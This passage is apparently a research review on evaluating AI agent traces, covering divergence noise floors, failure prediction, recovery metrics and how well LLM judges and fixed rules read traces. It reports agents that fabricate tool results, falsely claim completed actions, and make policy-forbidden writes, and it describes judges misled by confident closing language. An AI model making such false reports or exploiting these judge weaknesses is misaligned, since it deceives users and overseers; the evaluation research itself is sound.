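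The noise floor also differed between models and tasks. Llama 3.3 70B had an average divergence of 0.29, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the other five models. Divergence was 0.21 for deliberately vague requests and 0.11 for clearly specified ones. A cut-off taken from one model or one kind of task could therefore be badly wrong for another.

Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first divergences occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those steps. But even the tasks classed as hard took an average of three tool calls, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. The result is therefore weak evidence about where longer workflows diverge.

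Small differences between runs can matter more in medical work. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 50 tasks in which an agent may have to order tests, prescribe drugs or make referrals in a simulated records system. Each model did every task five times at each of two temperatures. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and on all 43 the orders differed between runs. On 28 of them, the orders differed in clinical content, such as the test code or the dose. The benchmark marked all five runs as failures on 22 of the 43.

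These agents were weak, with pass rates of 18% to 31%. No agent passed every run of a task while changing what it ordered between runs. The study is therefore good evidence that agents fail in different ways on different runs, but it doesn't show that successful agents vary as much.

It also shows how much the noise floor depends on what counts as the same event. At the lower temperature of 0.05, Llama placed orders on 21 tasks and never changed their clinical content between runs. But 10 of the 21 would have differed if the researchers had counted the readable label beside each code, which one run might write as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another as "Orthopedic surgery referral". Runs also differed in a way that only looked cosmetic, with some sending an order to the general address of the records system and others to the specific address for that type of order. When the researchers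 sent the same order to both, the server accepted it only at the specific address.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also note that the share of tasks with any difference between runs grows with the number of runs. Suppose an agent places its usual order 90% of the time and one alternative 10% of the time. The chance of seeing both is about 41% in five runs and 65% in ten, although the agent hasn't changed. The chance that two runs disagree is 18% regardless of the number of runs. Studies with different numbers of runs should therefore compare this pairwise disagreement rate. For Llama it was 0.33 at the lower temperature and 0.78 at the higher one.

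### Setting a cut-off above the noise

Researchers can use the clean runs to decide when a divergence is too large to put down to chance:

1. Run each task several times without a perturbation, under the conditions of the later test.
2. Calculate the divergence between pairs of these runs.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%, and find the value that only 5% of the clean pairs exceed.
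4. Flag a perturbed run only if its divergence from its clean run is above that value.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 31 of the 614 perturbed runs in the GAIA experiment would have been flagged even if they had been no different from clean ones.

The published summary of the clean runs only narrows this cut-off to between 0.1173 and about 0.53. A quarter of the pairs were at or above 0.1173, so the value that 5% exceed must be at least that high. The upper limit follows from the mean of 0.0501, which restricts how large the top values can be. The five extra Python calls, at 0.56, would be above any cut-off in this range, but the swapped files, at 0.5, could be on either side. Publishing the full list of clean distances would determine the exact cut-off.

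Short traces leave few cut-offs to choose from. Two four-event runs can differ only by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose 90% of clean pairs differ by 0, 6% by 0.25 and 4% by 0.5. Flagging every difference above 0 gives 10% false alarms, and flagging only those above 0.25 gives 4%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, and the 0.25 cut-off misses every single-event change.

Five clean runs per task are also too few to set a separate cut-off for each task. They form ten pairs, and each run appears in four of them, so one unusual run can determine the cut-off. Pooling 20 tasks gives 200 pairs and a steadier estimate, but the pooled cut-off will be too lenient for tasks where the agent always takes the same path and too strict for tasks where its path often varies.

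Clean runs must also be collected under the same technical conditions as the later test. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests at temperature 0, none of twelve prompts produced more than one output when the machine handled one request at a time. When it handled other requests at the same time, four of them did so in 20 attempts. With a hosted model, researchers may not know the temperature. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests agents for discrimination, faced this problem and measured the noise by repeating identical inputs. Its main model gave a different score on about two thirds of the repeated calls, so assuming a noise floor of zero would have been a serious mistake.

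The comparison used to set the cut-off must also involve the same number of runs as the later comparison. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows this with simulated data. Its monitor represents each run's written reasoning as a list of 128 numbers, then measures the distance between the average of 500 approved runs and the average of the latest 100. When the cut-off was set by splitting the approved runs into halves of 250 each and measuring the distance between them, the monitor flagged normal agents about 90% of the time, although the cut-off was intended to give 5% false alarms.

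This happens because small samples have noisier averages. The noise in the comparison of halves is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008. In actual use it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, which is 50% more. Because the distance combines 128 numbers, chance distances cluster tightly around their typical value, so an increase of that size pushes nearly all of them over the cut-off.

Narayanan and Nagaraj set the monitor's cut-offs by imitating the real comparison. They drew samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs, with replacement, measured the distance between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. With these cut-offs, the monitor passed all ten normal agents in the simulation and flagged all seven whose reasoning had been altered. The alterations were large, so the simulation tested the calibration more than the monitor's sensitivity.

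The 90% figure doesn't apply to edit distance, but the same mistake is possible. Suppose an agent picks at random between two good routes whose divergence is 0.5. If each run is compared with one clean run, half of the comparisons between clean runs give 0.5, so the cut-off has to be 0.5. If each run is compared with the closest of five clean runs, a clean run has no match only when all five took the other route. This happens 1 time in 32, or about 3%, so the cut-off can be 0. Using a cut-off of 0 when comparing with only one clean run would flag half of all normal runs.

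## Can a divergence threshold tell fragile from adaptive behaviour?

Repeated clean runs of an agent differ from one another by some amount, called the noise floor. A divergence above the noise floor is good evidence that a perturbation changed the agent's path. Mazhar and colleagues ask for a threshold that also separates fragile behaviour from adaptive behaviour. Their experiment with damaged files allows a first test, because they recorded how often the path changed and how often the outcome changed.

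### Did divergent runs end worse?

The outcome changed in about 50% of the runs that took a clearly different path (39.9 of 80.2) and in about 77% of the runs whose path stayed nearly the same (15.3 of 19.8). If divergence indicated fragility, the first rate should have been higher than the second.

If a developer had used the path changes as an alarm, it would have gone off in 72% of the runs whose outcome changed and 90% of the runs whose outcome stayed the same. An alarm that went off at random in 80% of runs would have caught more of the changed outcomes and raised fewer false alarms.

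This is likely because every one of these runs had a damaged input. An agent that carries on as before has probably missed the damage and used the bad data, whereas one that changes course may find sound data. Most inputs in everyday runs are sound, so an unchanged path there does not imply a 77% chance of trouble.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper gives no numerical cut-off for counting a run as divergent. Mazhar and colleagues say silent corruptions have a divergence of about 0 and detours diverge "substantially". A higher cut-off would move some runs with small differences into the stable group. If it moved about 49 of the roughly 247 detours and no other runs, the outcome would have changed in about 55% of runs in each group, closing the gap.

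The two groups may also contain different tasks. A question about an image might take the same three steps every time, with the outcome depending entirely on how the model reads the picture, while a question about a spreadsheet leaves more room for retries. Such a difference in tasks could produce the gap even if, within each task, the divergent runs were riskier. The stable group is also fairly small, at about 122 runs. A changed outcome isn't always worse, since some clean runs probably ended in a wrong answer.

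The figures are therefore good evidence against treating high divergence as a sign of a bad outcome, but only weak evidence that an unchanged path is dangerous. Mazhar and colleagues advise developers to consider the timing of the divergence, the kind of path change, the type of file and the purpose of the system when interpreting divergence.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

Divergence might still help predict failure on undamaged inputs. Researchers usually measure such predictions with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a method gives every task a risk score, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

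In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that each require facts from more than one document. Each model answered every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. At each step the agent could search for documents, read one or give its answer.

Agreement between runs at the second step barely predicted whether the majority answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B.

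Measures that used the complete runs did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78. For three of the models, the best measure was how widely the final answers varied, at 0.62 to 0.71. Mehta attributes the whole range to agreement between answers, but the 0.78 for Gemini came from counting how many different action sequences its ten runs produced. So variation in the action sequence contains some information about failure, at least for one model. The range also slightly overstates performance, because it includes only the best measure for each model.

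Much of this information is about how hard the question is. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of different action sequences and accuracy was still −0.49 for Gemini but only −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude.

Agents can also be consistently wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the ten runs followed at most two distinct action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. Such questions accounted for 61% of Claude's errors, and no divergence threshold would catch them.

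A cut-off on disagreement seems more useful for deciding when an agent shouldn't answer. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87% or 88% for three of the models, up from between 74% and 82% for single runs. This took three times the computation and left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy barely improved, from 72.2% to 73.4%.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

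Mehta's measures rank questions and can't show which of the ten runs went wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how easily evaluators can mistake an ability to rank tasks for an ability to identify failed runs. In their example, an agent tries two programming tasks ten times each and solves one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at the runs gives every run of the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the harder task a risk of 0.9.

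The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs the failure has the higher risk score, in 18 the scores tie, and in one the success has the higher score. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task, however, every run has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The same thing happens in large collections of runs. The researchers analysed about 80,000 runs of a coding agent with three Llama models, and compared this kind of predictor with one that reads the early part of each run:

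| Predictor | AUROC over all tasks | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one for deciding whether to interrupt an agent. The predictor that does best in the middle column never examines the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated such interruptions and found that stopping runs early became worthwhile only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

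Failures were also harder to predict for stronger models. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. A cut-off that works on a weak model may therefore fail on a stronger one.

These predictors used features such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools, so the study didn't directly test the divergence between two runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) comes closer. It kept the model and task fixed and compared each run with the tool calls that successful runs had in common, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in either set. Similarity averaged 0.06 higher for successful runs than for failed ones across 488 combinations of model and task.

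This difference was absent in the first half of each run. It grew later because one call off the common path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. When Lee's monitor restarted the one-third of runs that had strayed furthest by their midpoint, their success rate rose by 8.8 points.

This is the best evidence for a divergence threshold. It shows that straying from the common path can matter within a task and that acting on it can help. But a difference of 0.06 is too small to sort individual runs well. The common path is also the one that works under ordinary conditions, so if a tool breaks, an agent may have to leave that path to finish.

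In open-ended research, changing course is normal even when every tool works. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents abandoned a search direction in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, a test that requires finding obscure facts on the web, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and then combined the two clues. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps. On the fifth, it opened the page about the right man.

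A monitor that stopped runs when the agent changed direction or lost confidence would have ended this run just before it succeeded. Li and colleagues tested several measures of uncertainty across five models and three benchmarks, and none had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. The agents' stated confidence at the final step reached an AUROC of 0.85, so it was much more useful for deciding whether to retry after a run than whether to interrupt one.

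### Where the first change occurs

Mazhar and colleagues link a median position of first divergence below 0.1 to trouble with reading, and one above 0.3 to trouble with reasoning. Each median describes a type of perturbation, such as encoding errors. The position doesn't provide a second threshold, because they don't propose these values as limits for single runs and don't interpret the values in between.

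The timing of a divergence can help developers decide where to look. If damaged numbers usually change the path when the agent starts to calculate, a check just before the calculation might catch them. But the timing doesn't show whether the workflow is fragile. Symbols in a spreadsheet changed one run's path early without changing the answer, while damaged audio also changed paths early but often ended the run.

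Dividing the position of the first change by the length of the trace can also distort the diagnosis. Suppose the first change comes at the third event, which is position 2 counting from 0. If the run lasts 20 events, the value is 0.1. If the agent gives up after four events, the value is 0.5, which suggests a problem in later reasoning although the change happened at the same point.

The final length also isn't known during a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested one failure predictor after 25% of each run and again after a fixed number of turns that was similar on average. The AUROC was 0.63 at 25% and 0.57 at the fixed turn. The final length alone gave 0.61, so most of the apparent advantage of the 25% cutoff probably came from information that a live monitor wouldn't have. A monitor should therefore use the event number, and a later diagnosis could name the event, such as "while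 reading the file".

### A threshold for the disturbance

Another approach is to measure how large a disturbance has to be before the path changes. For workflows whose components pass results to one another, *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) defines a component's bifurcation threshold as the smallest change in its output that makes the workflow take a different path. It also separately measures changes in values, in the branches taken and in how often each component runs, so that a wrong figure and an extra loop aren't combined into one score.

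The approach suits workflows that respond unevenly to changes. On two connections between components in a business system, most changes shrank, but 12% to 23% grew by more than half, and a few grew about sevenfold. Some large effects began with one changed word in a search query, which made the search return different documents.

A low bifurcation threshold matches part of the definition of fragility, because a small cause has a visible effect. But the effect is only a change of path, and the new path may be a good one. The threshold also falls to zero if noise sometimes changes the workflow's path when the component's output is identical. A more practical threshold would be the smallest change that alters the path clearly more often than noise alone does.

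### Repetition, cost, harm and awareness

The working definitions of fragile and adaptive behaviour depend on the outcome, whether the agent followed the rules, the resources it used and whether its recovery is repeatable. Divergence measures none of these, so an evaluator needs other evidence from the trace and from repeated runs.

One successful detour could be luck, so testing whether a workflow recovers reliably takes repeated runs. If a workflow recovers with probability p, it recovers in all of n independent runs with probability pⁿ. A workflow that recovers only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of recovering in all five of five runs, so five repeats can expose a very unreliable recovery but are too few to show that a recovery is reliable. With 20 runs, a workflow needs an 86% recovery rate to have the same 5% chance of recovering every time.

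A limit on extra steps has to allow for a sensible response to the fault. In trials by Kraishan, a timeout or a wrong value added about half a step to the average run, a missing tool added 1.5 steps, and a renamed parameter added 1.9. An agent that properly handles a renamed parameter will therefore look wasteful compared with one that waits out a timeout.

Attempts to recover from a fault can also look like loops. Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of Kraishan's trials with a fault, but they repeated the call with identical arguments in under 2%. A trace comparison that ignores arguments would count most of these attempts to fix the problem as pointless repetition.

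The same retry can be harmless or harmful depending on the tool. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a fault in which a server carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. The agent sees a timeout and doesn't know whether, for example, the customer has already paid.

In the main study, two small Llama models worked on 12 business tasks. When the harness simply retried after an error, 53% of the trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. The rate was 60% for a subscription renewal but zero for a change to a database's structure, because the database rejected the second attempt. Both workflows had the same structure, in which a call failed and the agent called the tool again. Sah and colleagues classify effects as reversible, compensable (a later action can make up for them) or irreversible, and a trace must include this information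 if it is to be used to tell a safe retry from a dangerous one.

An agent that notices a fault and works around it deserves more confidence than one that reaches the right answer by accident. But the link between noticing a fault and recovering from it is fairly weak. In Kraishan's trials, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent had noticed the fault. After Kraishan also controlled for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29, an association that could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

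Agents can't always notice a problem, either. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a shortened result, unlike a failed call, comes with no error message. Agents in that study sometimes made up results even after a clear error message. Xu and colleagues found that agents often passed on altered information without recognising that it had changed. Whether an agent noticed a problem is therefore more useful for explaining a result than for deciding whether a workflow is fragile.

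### How GraceBench measures recovery

GraceBench, the test of phone agents, has a map of valid routes for each task, so it can measure path recovery: whether an agent that has left every valid route returns to one. Zhang and colleagues define three quantities:

recovery rate = deviations followed by a return / all deviations

latency = step of the return − step where the deviation began

recovery ability = average of 1 / latency over all deviations

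A deviation with no return contributes 0 to recovery ability, and any latency below 1 counts as 1. The measure excludes runs without a deviation because the agent has nothing to recover from.

Suppose an agent deviates three times. It returns after one step the first time, after four steps the second time, and never the third time. Its recovery rate is 2/3, or 0.67. Its average latency, which counts only the two returns, is 2.5 steps. Its recovery ability is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 0.42.

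GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the eleven models, 63.9% both with detailed directions and with only a short goal. It also had the lowest recovery ability in both conditions, about 0.45, and returned from 56% and 58% of its deviations. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, returned from 82% and 83% of its deviations but succeeded on 17% and 24% of the tasks.

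This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse at recovering, because the models were recovering from different mistakes. Suppose agent A makes ten easy mistakes and ten hard ones, and recovers from nine of the easy ones and four of the hard ones. Its recovery rate is 13/20, or 65%. Agent B never makes the easy mistakes, but it makes the same ten hard ones and recovers from five. Its recovery rate is only 50%, even though it makes fewer mistakes and is better at recovering from the hard ones.

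GPT-5.6 Sol deviated on 12% and 19% of its steps in the two conditions, compared with 33% and 38% for GUI-Owl. This difference may explain part of the result, but not necessarily all of it, because GLM-5.3-Flash deviated even less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and still returned from 69% and 71% of its deviations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that rankings by recovery ability depend on which errors occur, and don't present theirs as a general ranking of competence.

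Returning to a valid route seems to help a run succeed. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same task that had deviated at a similar point after similar progress. Those that returned within three steps succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the others. Milder mistakes are easier to correct, which may explain some of the difference.

However, of the 1,301 runs that recovered every time they left the path, only 408 (31%) completed the task. After accounting for whether a run returned, the researchers found no detectable benefit from returning faster. That makes the recovery rate easier to justify than recovery ability, which gives a return after two steps half the credit of a return after one.

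A fairer comparison gives every agent the same fault. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues pair each run that has a fault with a clean run of the same task, and count recoveries only where the clean run succeeded:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeed / pairs in which the clean run succeeds

In the main study, 83.5% of clean runs succeeded. The conditional recovery rate, which includes only pairs whose clean run succeeded, was 46.7%. Dividing by all pairs would have given 39.0%, but would have counted some agents as failing to recover on tasks they couldn't do in the first place. Requiring a successful clean run also excludes runs that "recover" by reproducing a clean run's wrong answer.

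This method has its own, smaller selection problem, because a stronger model qualifies on more tasks and some of these will be harder. On the tasks both Llama models could do, the smaller model recovered more often (54% versus 45%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between models should therefore use only tasks on which all the models succeed without the fault.

### An illustrative decision rule

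The following rule combines this evidence. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it or its cut-offs. It classifies a workflow's response to one perturbation on one task:

1. Run the task 20 times without the perturbation. Continue only if at least 18 runs end correctly and none causes serious harm or breaks a binding rule. Otherwise, the workflow has a problem that the perturbation didn't cause.
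2. Run it 20 times with the perturbation. If any run causes serious harm or breaks a binding rule, the response is fragile.
3. If fewer than 18 perturbed runs end correctly, the response is fragile. If the agent has no way to get sound data, a clear report of the problem counts as a correct ending.
4. If the median perturbed run costs more than twice as much as the median clean run, the response is fragile.
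5. Otherwise, the response is adaptive if most of the perturbed runs diverge by more than the noise cut-off. If they don't, the workflow was unaffected.

Here is how it would apply to four invented runs, each repeated 20 times. All four workflows pass the first step, and the noise cut-off is 0.25. Divergence and cost are medians.

| Invented run | Divergence | Correct endings | Runs with serious harm | Cost ratio | Agent noticed | Verdict |
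|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Symbols appear in numeric cells, and the agent removes them | 0.44 | 19 | 0 | 1.4 | 18 | Adaptive |
| **B.** A tool misreads one sales figure | 0.00 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | Fragile |
| **C.** A refund goes through but the tool reports a timeout, and the agent retries | 0.20 | 20 | 12 | 1.1 | 20 | Fragile |
| **D.** A column has a new name, and the agent tries many ways to find it | 0.60 | 19 | 0 | 3.8 | 17 | Fragile |

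No divergence threshold separates run A from the other three, because B and C diverge less and D diverges more. For C, the endpoint check confirms only that a refund went through, so it passes all 20 runs even though 12 customers received two refunds. The agent noticed the timeout every time, and its response caused the duplicate refunds.

Run D would be judged adaptive, with no change in the agent's behaviour, if the workflow's owner were willing to pay four times the usual cost. Divergence plays only a minor part throughout, separating workflows that changed course and coped from those that the perturbation hardly affected.

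With 20 runs, the third step still makes a fair number of errors. A workflow that ends correctly 95% of the time would fail it about 8% of the time, and one that ends correctly 80% of the time would pass it about 21% of the time. Rare harm is even harder to rule out. A workflow that harms one customer in a hundred has an 82% chance of harming none in 20 runs. Rejecting a 1% rate of harm at the usual 95% confidence level would take 299 runs without harm.

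### How to validate such a rule

Validating the rule requires a standard that doesn't come from it. People could read the traces and judge which workflows are fragile, without seeing the divergence scores or the rule's classifications. GraceBench's audit of its step labels is a good example to follow, because the reviewers also didn't know which model had acted or whether the run had succeeded. Agreement was lowest for recoveries, with a kappa of 0.77. "Fragile" is a broader judgement than "returned to the path", so researchers would first have to check whether two people agree on it. If they often disagree, the definition needs to be improved before anyone adjusts a cut-off.

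Testing the rule against human labels alone could be circular. If the reviewers' instructions define fragility by outcomes, harm and cost, a rule based on the same three criteria will almost automatically match their labels. A stricter test would apply the rule to one set of perturbations, then check whether the workflows classified as fragile fail more often under new ones.

The cut-offs also need testing on tasks that weren't used to choose them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. In their simulation of early stopping, they chose the cut-offs on 250 tasks and evaluated them on another 250. If runs were split at random, a rule could appear to recognise failing runs when it had only learned which tasks are hard. For the same reason, the evaluation should compare the rule with a predictor that uses only the task's failure rate, and with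 a version of the rule that leaves out divergence. The second comparison shows whether the rule needs divergence to reach any of the verdicts that matter.

A rule that works in one harness may not work in another. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tests three agent frameworks and two sizes of the same open model. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Tool faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, but the frameworks differed in how well they tolerated the faults. In UndoBench, by contrast, two frameworks had nearly identical conditional recovery rates, 47.0% and 46.5%. The effect of the harness therefore seems to depend on how it handles errors, and evaluators can't assume in advance that the effect will be large or small.

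The last choice is how to weigh the two kinds of mistake. If checking a run costs r and catching a changed outcome saves m, a check is worthwhile when the chance of a changed outcome is greater than r / m. For a payment, r might be £5 and m £500, so any risk above 1% would justify a check. For a summary that someone will read anyway, r might be £3 and m £5, so the risk would have to exceed 60%.

In the damaged-file experiment, the risk was about 50% for divergent runs and 77% for stable ones. With the limit at 1%, the developer should therefore check every run with a damaged input. With the limit at 60%, the developer should check only the runs whose path did not change.

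## Who or what can read traces reliably?

A trace is useful only if someone or something can read it, and many are long. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a public set of failed runs by the multi-agent system Magentic-One. The traces averaged about 83,000 characters, about as many as a 14,000-word essay, and the longest had 361,000. An agent at their company, Huawei, investigates cloud failures and produces hundreds of traces a day.

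People can't read every trace, so evaluators also use fixed rules and LLM judges. A fixed rule is a program that gives the same result every time but checks only what its author thought to test. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the trace and returns a verdict. It can interpret what a message means, but a confidently worded one can mislead it. Human annotators can weigh a policy against the circumstances of a case, but they are slow and often disagree.

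### Four evaluators on the same runs

In November 2026, Im compared four automatic evaluators on 2,160 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Two GPT-4.1 models each attempted 90 airline and shop tasks, three times under each of four safeguard settings. The evaluators were:

- **Final-state scoring**, the benchmark's own method.
- **An LLM judge**, GPT-4.1-mini, which read each conversation and its tool calls twice.
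- **The same judge with the company's policy** added to its instructions.
- **A write-expected check**, which compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the trace records one.

The judge gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of runs, but it agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2%. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that final-state scoring failed, which accounts for nearly all the disagreement. A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with final-state scoring 53.4% of the time. The judge's consistency is also weak evidence of careful reading, since two judges that each passed 95% of runs at random would agree about 90% of the time.

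To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. In 11 runs the agent made a forbidden write. In one of them, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

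The judge passed all 11 of these runs, with or without the policy. It had read shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with full ones and added two stronger models:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about writes caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
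| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write-expected check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly a better judge than the smaller models, but it still passed more than half of the forbidden writes. Giving it the policy made it stricter but didn't help it tell good runs from bad ones. It then caught every forbidden write, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which the annotators found nothing wrong.

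### Why the write-expected check is not a general solution

The check caught all 11 runs with forbidden writes largely because of how Im defined them. A run counted if the annotators thought the decision was wrong and the agent had made a write that the task didn't call for, and the check flags every such write. Its result across all wrong decisions, 24 caught out of 53, is a fairer measure. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a required write but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

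The check also requires knowing in advance whether a write is due. In τ²-bench, task authors have already worked this out. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request, but the type often doesn't determine whether a write is due. Under the airline's 24-hour rule, for example, an agent may have to accept a cancellation request one day and refuse the same request a week later. Someone would have to apply the policy correctly to each customer's case, which the agent failed to do.

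Final-state scoring also marked all 11 runs as failures, as it usually does after a forbidden write. It caught more of the wrong decisions than any judge except the one that failed most of the correct runs. Checking the final state thoroughly therefore answers part of the complaint about endpoint scores, but only where someone has specified the right final state. It still misses skipped lookups and false statements.

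None of the evaluators was much use for judging whether the agent had followed the policy. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, the four evaluators in the main experiment agreed with the human labels on 60% to 67% of runs, which is less than the 69% they would have scored by answering "compliant" every time.

The annotators found this question hard as well. Before discussing their labels, they agreed about the request in 84% of runs, the write in 75% and the policy in 65%. After they met to clarify the policy criteria, their agreement on policy rose to 74%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.31 because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining disagreements together, so the final policy labels are less certain than the others.

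### What judges overlook

Im cites a finding that judges detected only 45% of faults in runs whose final outcome was correct. The figure comes from Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), and it overstates what the judge detected. Mohammadi built a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then used a program to insert one fault at a time, producing 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. The judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the final reply.

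Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply exactly as it was in the clean run, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault, because it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

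For faults that left the outcome correct, the 45% shrinks to a difference of about 5 percentage points. The problem is even clearer with a smaller judge, which caught 99% of all faults only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that didn't affect the reply and none of the 100 clean runs. But it rarely checked the reply. The program had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge flagged an apology voucher all 8 times, but it flagged the other three promises in only 1 of 42 runs. In one run the judge passed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the trace.

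Planted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When a language model replaced the scripted agent, rule-based checks found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13.

Confident language explains some of the errors on natural runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, collected τ²-bench runs in which the agent told the customer that it had completed an action but the database showed that it had not. Five judge models tried to separate these runs from real successes under several sets of instructions, and the best AUROC was 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with words like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome.

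Advani also tested judges on coding agents that write no closing message. The judges seemed to take a long series of calls as a sign of success, even when none of the calls changed anything, and their best AUROC was only 0.54.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls this preference trajectory-length bias and proposes testing for it by adding redundant steps to a correct run and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version. Another test, for "argument blindness", alters a value passed to a tool. KC has published results only for written answers, not for agent traces. On written answers, a small judge preferred padded text 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi.

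Mohammadi's experiments provide some evidence about tool-call arguments. When the judge could see every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product code. When told to check each step, it flagged all 50. At least for this model, the instructions explain much of the failure to flag these errors.

### Where fixed rules go wrong

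A rule can be consistent and still give a misleading label. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, audited several rules that label agents' behaviour, checking whether each trace contained observable evidence for its label. Eight models solved school maths problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result in 15% of calls. One rule labelled a repeat of the same calculation as verification.

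If the calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30, and the agent carries on with 30, the rule records no verification, although the agent clearly didn't rely on the calculator. Depending on the model, such silent corrections followed between 10% and 85% of the faults with traceable effects. The rule also made the opposite mistake, counting repeated calls by an agent stuck in a loop as verification.

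One of the researchers reviewed 81 of the rule's labels and agreed with 83% of them, but kappa was only 0.29 because most traces contained no verification. Two other annotators, who hadn't seen the labels, agreed with each other no better. So part of the problem is that "verified" has no clear meaning, which a better program wouldn't fix.

For some faults, neither the wrong value nor the right one appeared again in the trace, so the accurate label is "can't tell" rather than "the error didn't spread". Technical failures can also distort labels. On a chemistry task with working tools, one model scored 52% overall but 97% on the runs where the server had passed on its tool calls correctly. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing each label with its evidence, whether the rule's question applied, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction.

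Rules that require an exact result also reject good work. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. The experts agreed with 84% of the passes given by the benchmarks' own rules, but the rules passed only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One agent was asked which national park is closest to Maine's largest city and answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park. The rule failed the answer because it accepted only the park's name.

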